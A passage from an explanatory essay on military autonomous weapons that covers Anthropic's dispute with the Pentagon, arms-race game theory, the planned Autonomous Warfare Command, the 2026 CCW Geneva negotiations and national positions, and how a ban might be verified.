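Henderson worried that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Automation already leaves fewer people who can object to an unlawful strike. A supplier's engineers are among the few people who understand how a model fails, and the ruling makes it riskier for their employer to act on what they know. However, Anthropic's refusal differs from a soldier's, because a soldier's duty to refuse covers only plainly illegal orders and the uses Anthropic refused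 may well be legal.

### If rivals show no restraint

Advocates of faster adoption argue that such scruples put democracies at a dangerous disadvantage. Russian developers have already designed a drone swarm whose onboard model would choose its own targets. A side that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose its drones, its soldiers and eventually the war to a side that does not, and the winner will then set the rules. In the advocates' view, restraint by an American company would not prevent autonomous killing, but would only ensure that less scrupulous governments are better at it.

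A simple game shows what this argument depends on. The numbers are arbitrary scores for how well a democracy does, and *c* is the cost to it of the weapon's own errors, such as dead civilians, lost allies and friendly fire:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Democracy deploys | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Whatever the rival does, deploying adds one point to the democracy's score and subtracts *c*. If *c* is 0.5, the democracy should therefore deploy. If the rival has the same scores, it will deploy too, and both will end up with 0.5 when they could have had 3 if both had held back. They could avoid this only through an agreement that each can check (attempts to reach one are discussed below). If *c* is 2, the democracy does better by holding back even when its rival deploys.

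The argument from competition therefore depends on how reliable the weapon is, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon originally disagreed about. The value of *c* is probably small for a battery facing a hundred incoming missiles, when waiting is extremely dangerous, but it may be very large for a language model that picks out people in a town. It is also lower for a government that does not mind killing civilians, so a weapon that makes sense for that government may be a bad choice for a democracy.

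Advocates can answer that this is their complaint, because the democracy still scores 0 against a rival that deploys, and 0 may mean defeat. Waiting also has a drawback that the table omits. An army that never fields a weapon learns little about its faults, and may have to discover them in a hurry once a war has started.

A rival's conduct does not change what the law requires. Anthropic's refusal probably hurts the United States less than either side implied, because the Pentagon can build autonomous weapons without Claude. The Russian drones used against Zaporizhzhia, for example, ran on a cheap onboard computer without a large language model.

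### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army, although France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

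The memo, dated 30 November, says the team should consult Congress by the end of December, name a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. It describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that each drone should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. Many of these drones will have human pilots, so we can't tell from the command's name how many will choose their own targets. But staff at a headquarters judged on speed and price will have reasons to find the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 slow. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, is one of the officials who conduct those reviews.

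Congress has more influence over the new command than it had over Anthropic's contract, because creating a command of this kind requires legislation. It could approve the command only if the directive's reviews are written into law, so that no official could waive them without its consent. If Congress does not act, however, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

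## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A treaty agreed there could restrain the Pentagon and its rivals. At the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), from 16 to 21 November 2026, governments told a group of experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. A large majority of participating governments had wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

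### How one state can block a text

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. Five protocols contain its rules on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would probably form a sixth protocol.

The members decide by consensus, so one objection blocks a text even if 127 states support it. A state rarely has to block a text openly, because it can offer its agreement in return for deleting a phrase, then ask for another deletion the next day. But consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the CCW in the 1990s and won a ban outside it in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European democracies that border Russia or Belarus gave notice that they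 were leaving.

Informal meetings on autonomous weapons led in 2017 to a Group of Governmental Experts, which any CCW member state can attend. In 2023 the members asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, wrote a draft and revised it over three years. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

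### The experts' text of September 2026

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had "stopped the clock" on the 4th. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the full wording and criticises its breadth. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording may cover any networked sensor or analysis program that could help find targets, and states might then have to review each one as part of a weapon.

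The definition depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said this on the record before the adoption without a vote, and added that the purpose engineers designed the system for is irrelevant. American officials have preferred to classify weapons by how people use them. A statement by the United States (2020) describes a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator fires it at a particular tank, it is semi-autonomous, but if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find one, it may count as autonomous.

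The report partly accommodates this view, as it appears to exclude attacks on a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, for instance as a particular formation. A weapon given only a type of object to attack is still covered. The exception is hard to reconcile with a test of capability, because the same missile could meet the definition in one attack and not in another.

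The group weakened the rest of the text in its last days. The table compares the adopted report with earlier drafts, using Human Rights Watch's account, the chair's own summary and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | No use of a system whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of war |
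| Quality of the software | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
| Human role | Human judgement and control, with practical measures | Control and human judgement, with some measures |
| Kinds of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (dropped by July) | No such limit |
| Design and development | Mentioned | Removed |
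| Ethics | Mentioned | Removed |

The draft that the group discussed in March recognised that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, a point Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). The adopted report also has provisions on responsibility and accountability. Such a rule prevents a government from blaming the software, but it does not settle which person is accountable or whether a company must pay (both discussed above).

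Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating that, in its view, the report creates no new obligations and "control" does not mean direct control of a weapon throughout its use. Other governments may interpret "control" more strictly, but the consensus does not commit Türkiye to their interpretation.

### Lavender and the jammed drone

Lavender, the Israeli program used in Gaza, falls outside the definition because an officer approved each name. Human intervention is enough to exclude a system, even if it lasts only 20 seconds. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warned that a focus on autonomous weapons could lead regulators to overlook decision-support systems that greatly increase civilian deaths.

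If the army connected Lavender to drones that could attack the people on its list without approval, the rules would cover the combined system. Because the test is what the system can do, they could apply even while officers still approved every strike. But an army that wanted to avoid the rules could build the system to always require a human click, and hire people just to provide it.

The definition more clearly covers the jammed drone in section one, which attacked the farm workers' tractor, because its commander had given it a type of target and a stretch of road. If she had sent it against a particular column that her scouts had found, it would apparently be exempt, even though the column could have driven off and a tractor could have taken its place.

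Even for the drone they cover, the rules might not have prevented the attack. Under Türkiye's interpretation, losing the link would probably not break the rules, because the commander had authorised the mission in advance. A critic could argue that nobody understood the drone's likely effects on farmland, where nobody had tested it. That argument would have been easier to make under the July draft, which required the targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable.

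### What each side wants

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans and a set of restrictions. The first ban covers systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and limit. The second covers systems that target people. It would prohibit developing or using any that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase borrowed from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons once armies have them.

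Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank does not change status the way a civilian bus does in the ICRC's example, where the bus carries troops for a day and then goes back to carrying passengers. The rule would forbid the drones aimed at propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the "person" category in the Russian swarm design. It would allow the drone in section one, because its intended targets were armoured vehicles. The farm workers' safety in that case would depend on the requirements for testing and predictability.

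Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, wants much the same bans and has pressed governments to start negotiating from the experts' text. It objects on moral as well as practical grounds, arguing that letting a machine sort people by sensor data and kill them denies their dignity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called such weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*.

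The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because it thinks the law of war already governs these weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported a senior diplomat's view that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft. In March its delegation reportedly proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care", which describes an attitude and would be much harder to test. In a submission to the UN, the United States made a better argument, that progress in AI may make technical criteria obsolete. A 2017 treaty banning a particular kind of neural network would now be useless. But this objection does not apply to the ICRC's bans, which depend on what a weapon attacks and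 how well people can predict it.

Russia also holds that existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. He accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. He also called the CCW the best place for the talks and said discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW that it would not have over a treaty others negotiated outside it.

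China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Its own proposal, in a 2022 paper, describes "unacceptable" systems as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a system must have all of these features to be unacceptable, hardly any army would want one, and the proposal would ban almost nothing that China or anyone else is building.

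India and Türkiye both say existing law suffices. This view has some merit, because most of the harm described in the earlier sections, including the strike on the school in Minab, involved conduct that the law of war arguably already forbids. New rules would not have made those commanders check their data. But existing law does not specify how long an uncrewed weapon may search without contact or how much testing it needs first, and the states that say the law is clear have not agreed on the answers.

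### The night of 20 November

The Review Conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to the wording:

| When | What the group would do |
|---|---|
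| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments (all still disputed) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
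| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States had argued for voluntary norms all week. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text, because it did not have to take a position once Russia objected.

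The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The members will have to agree to the recommendation by consensus too. The campaign Stop Killer Robots headlined its count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

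Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward". Løvold thinks states serious about new rules will have to seek them elsewhere. A precedent gives the Swiss view some support. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions without fixing its legal status, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But Løvold's pessimism seems better founded, because the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate" and Russia spent a night keeping that word out of the new one.

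### Softer routes

Governments have also made promises about military AI that do not bind them legally:

| Route | Support | Content |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) | All NATO members | Lawfulness, responsibility, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, reducing bias |
| Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, launched by the United States (2023) | 58 states by late 2024 | Legal reviews, testing, trained staff, oversight by senior officials, the ability to switch systems off |
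| REAIM summits on responsible military AI | About 60 states at The Hague (2023), 61 at Seoul (2024), 35 of the 85 present at A Coruña (2026) | General principles and a plan for further work |
| UN General Assembly, votes in its disarmament committee | 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions (2023), 161 to 3 with 13 (2024), 156 to 5 with 8 (2025) | Calls for consultations and progress towards rules, but no rules |

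Apart from the General Assembly resolutions, these texts cover military AI in general, so they apply to Lavender and to the Maven system used against Iran, both of which fall outside the Geneva definition. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, suggested that states may be missing a chance to connect the two discussions. States can also agree on the softer texts more quickly, but a government can drop them without penalty. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but not the one at A Coruña. It voted for the General Assembly resolutions of 2023 and 2024, then joined Russia in voting against the next one.

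"Governability" in NATO's list means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. A drone that has lost its link does not easily meet that standard. In September, the experts cut terms including explainability, traceability and reliability from the Geneva text, though all the allies had accepted these three in 2021. In den Bosch acknowledged, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed language in the law of war. A government may be willing to promise reliability to its allies but not want a treaty that would let an enemy accuse it of falling short.

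### Do liberal democracies share a position?

Democracies in the Geneva talks generally accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that people must exercise judgement over them, and that people remain responsible. They disagree about whether these principles require a new treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria said in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing. Switzerland wants to ban some systems and regulate the others. Britain was more guarded and asked for a way forward that could "command broad support". France could accept the experts' text but stressed that it was not a treaty. Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and other states submitted draft articles in 2024 that built on the existing law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the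 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The United States opposed a treaty mandate outright.

Geography probably explains part of this. Ireland and New Zealand do not expect an invasion, whereas Estonia borders Russia and was one of the five states that gave up the landmine ban. A democracy that expects to be outnumbered may see autonomous weapons as a way to save its soldiers. Democracies have not agreed on a standard beyond the law of war, so critics cannot simply accuse an army of breaking the democratic standard when it uses a weapon that chooses its own targets. Democracies could agree on a ban on targeting people. Ukraine, a democracy, has reportedly restricted autonomous attacks on personnel, which suggests that an army can accept such a limit even when fighting for its country's survival, though the Ukrainian government is discussing looser rules.

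### Could anyone verify a ban?

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images and take samples at a chemical plant, but examining the tank-hunting missile in the American example would not show them whether its owner planned to use it lawfully. The difference between lawful and unlawful use may be a software setting, which an army could change after the inspectors left. Governments also guard this software closely. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

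Forbidden code would be hard to identify even if inspectors had access to a weapon's software. A drone that must never attack people still needs software that detects them in order to avoid them, so finding the category "person" in its memory is weak evidence that it is built to attack people. Inspectors would have to establish what the drone does when it detects a person, which may depend on a single line of code.

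Checking attacks after the event is more promising. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the command he gave. The army would immediately send an international body a short digital fingerprint calculated from the record. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different one. Inspectors could then ask to see a random selection of the records.

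If an army carries out 10,000 drone attacks and 1 per cent of them break the ban, inspectors who open 300 records at random have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one violation. If only one attack in 1,000 breaks the ban, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. These figures assume that the army registers every attack and records it honestly. A drone that loses its link because of jamming may be destroyed with its records, and the army could blame jamming for every missing file. The records also show only that someone gave a command, so each of the 20-second approvals in Gaza would have passed the inspection.

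Captured weapons provide evidence outside their owner's control. The drones used against Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antennas, and their code was unencrypted. A treaty body could examine such wreckage and publish its findings, although a careful army would encrypt the code and fit an antenna it did not use.

The CCW's 1995 protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies have largely respected it although it has no system of verification. But armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers. Autonomous drones that keep working under jamming are much more useful to them, so each side in a war would have more reason to cheat on a ban and to suspect the other of cheating. Armies would give up less under a ban limited to weapons that target people, because they could still use autonomous drones against tanks and radars.
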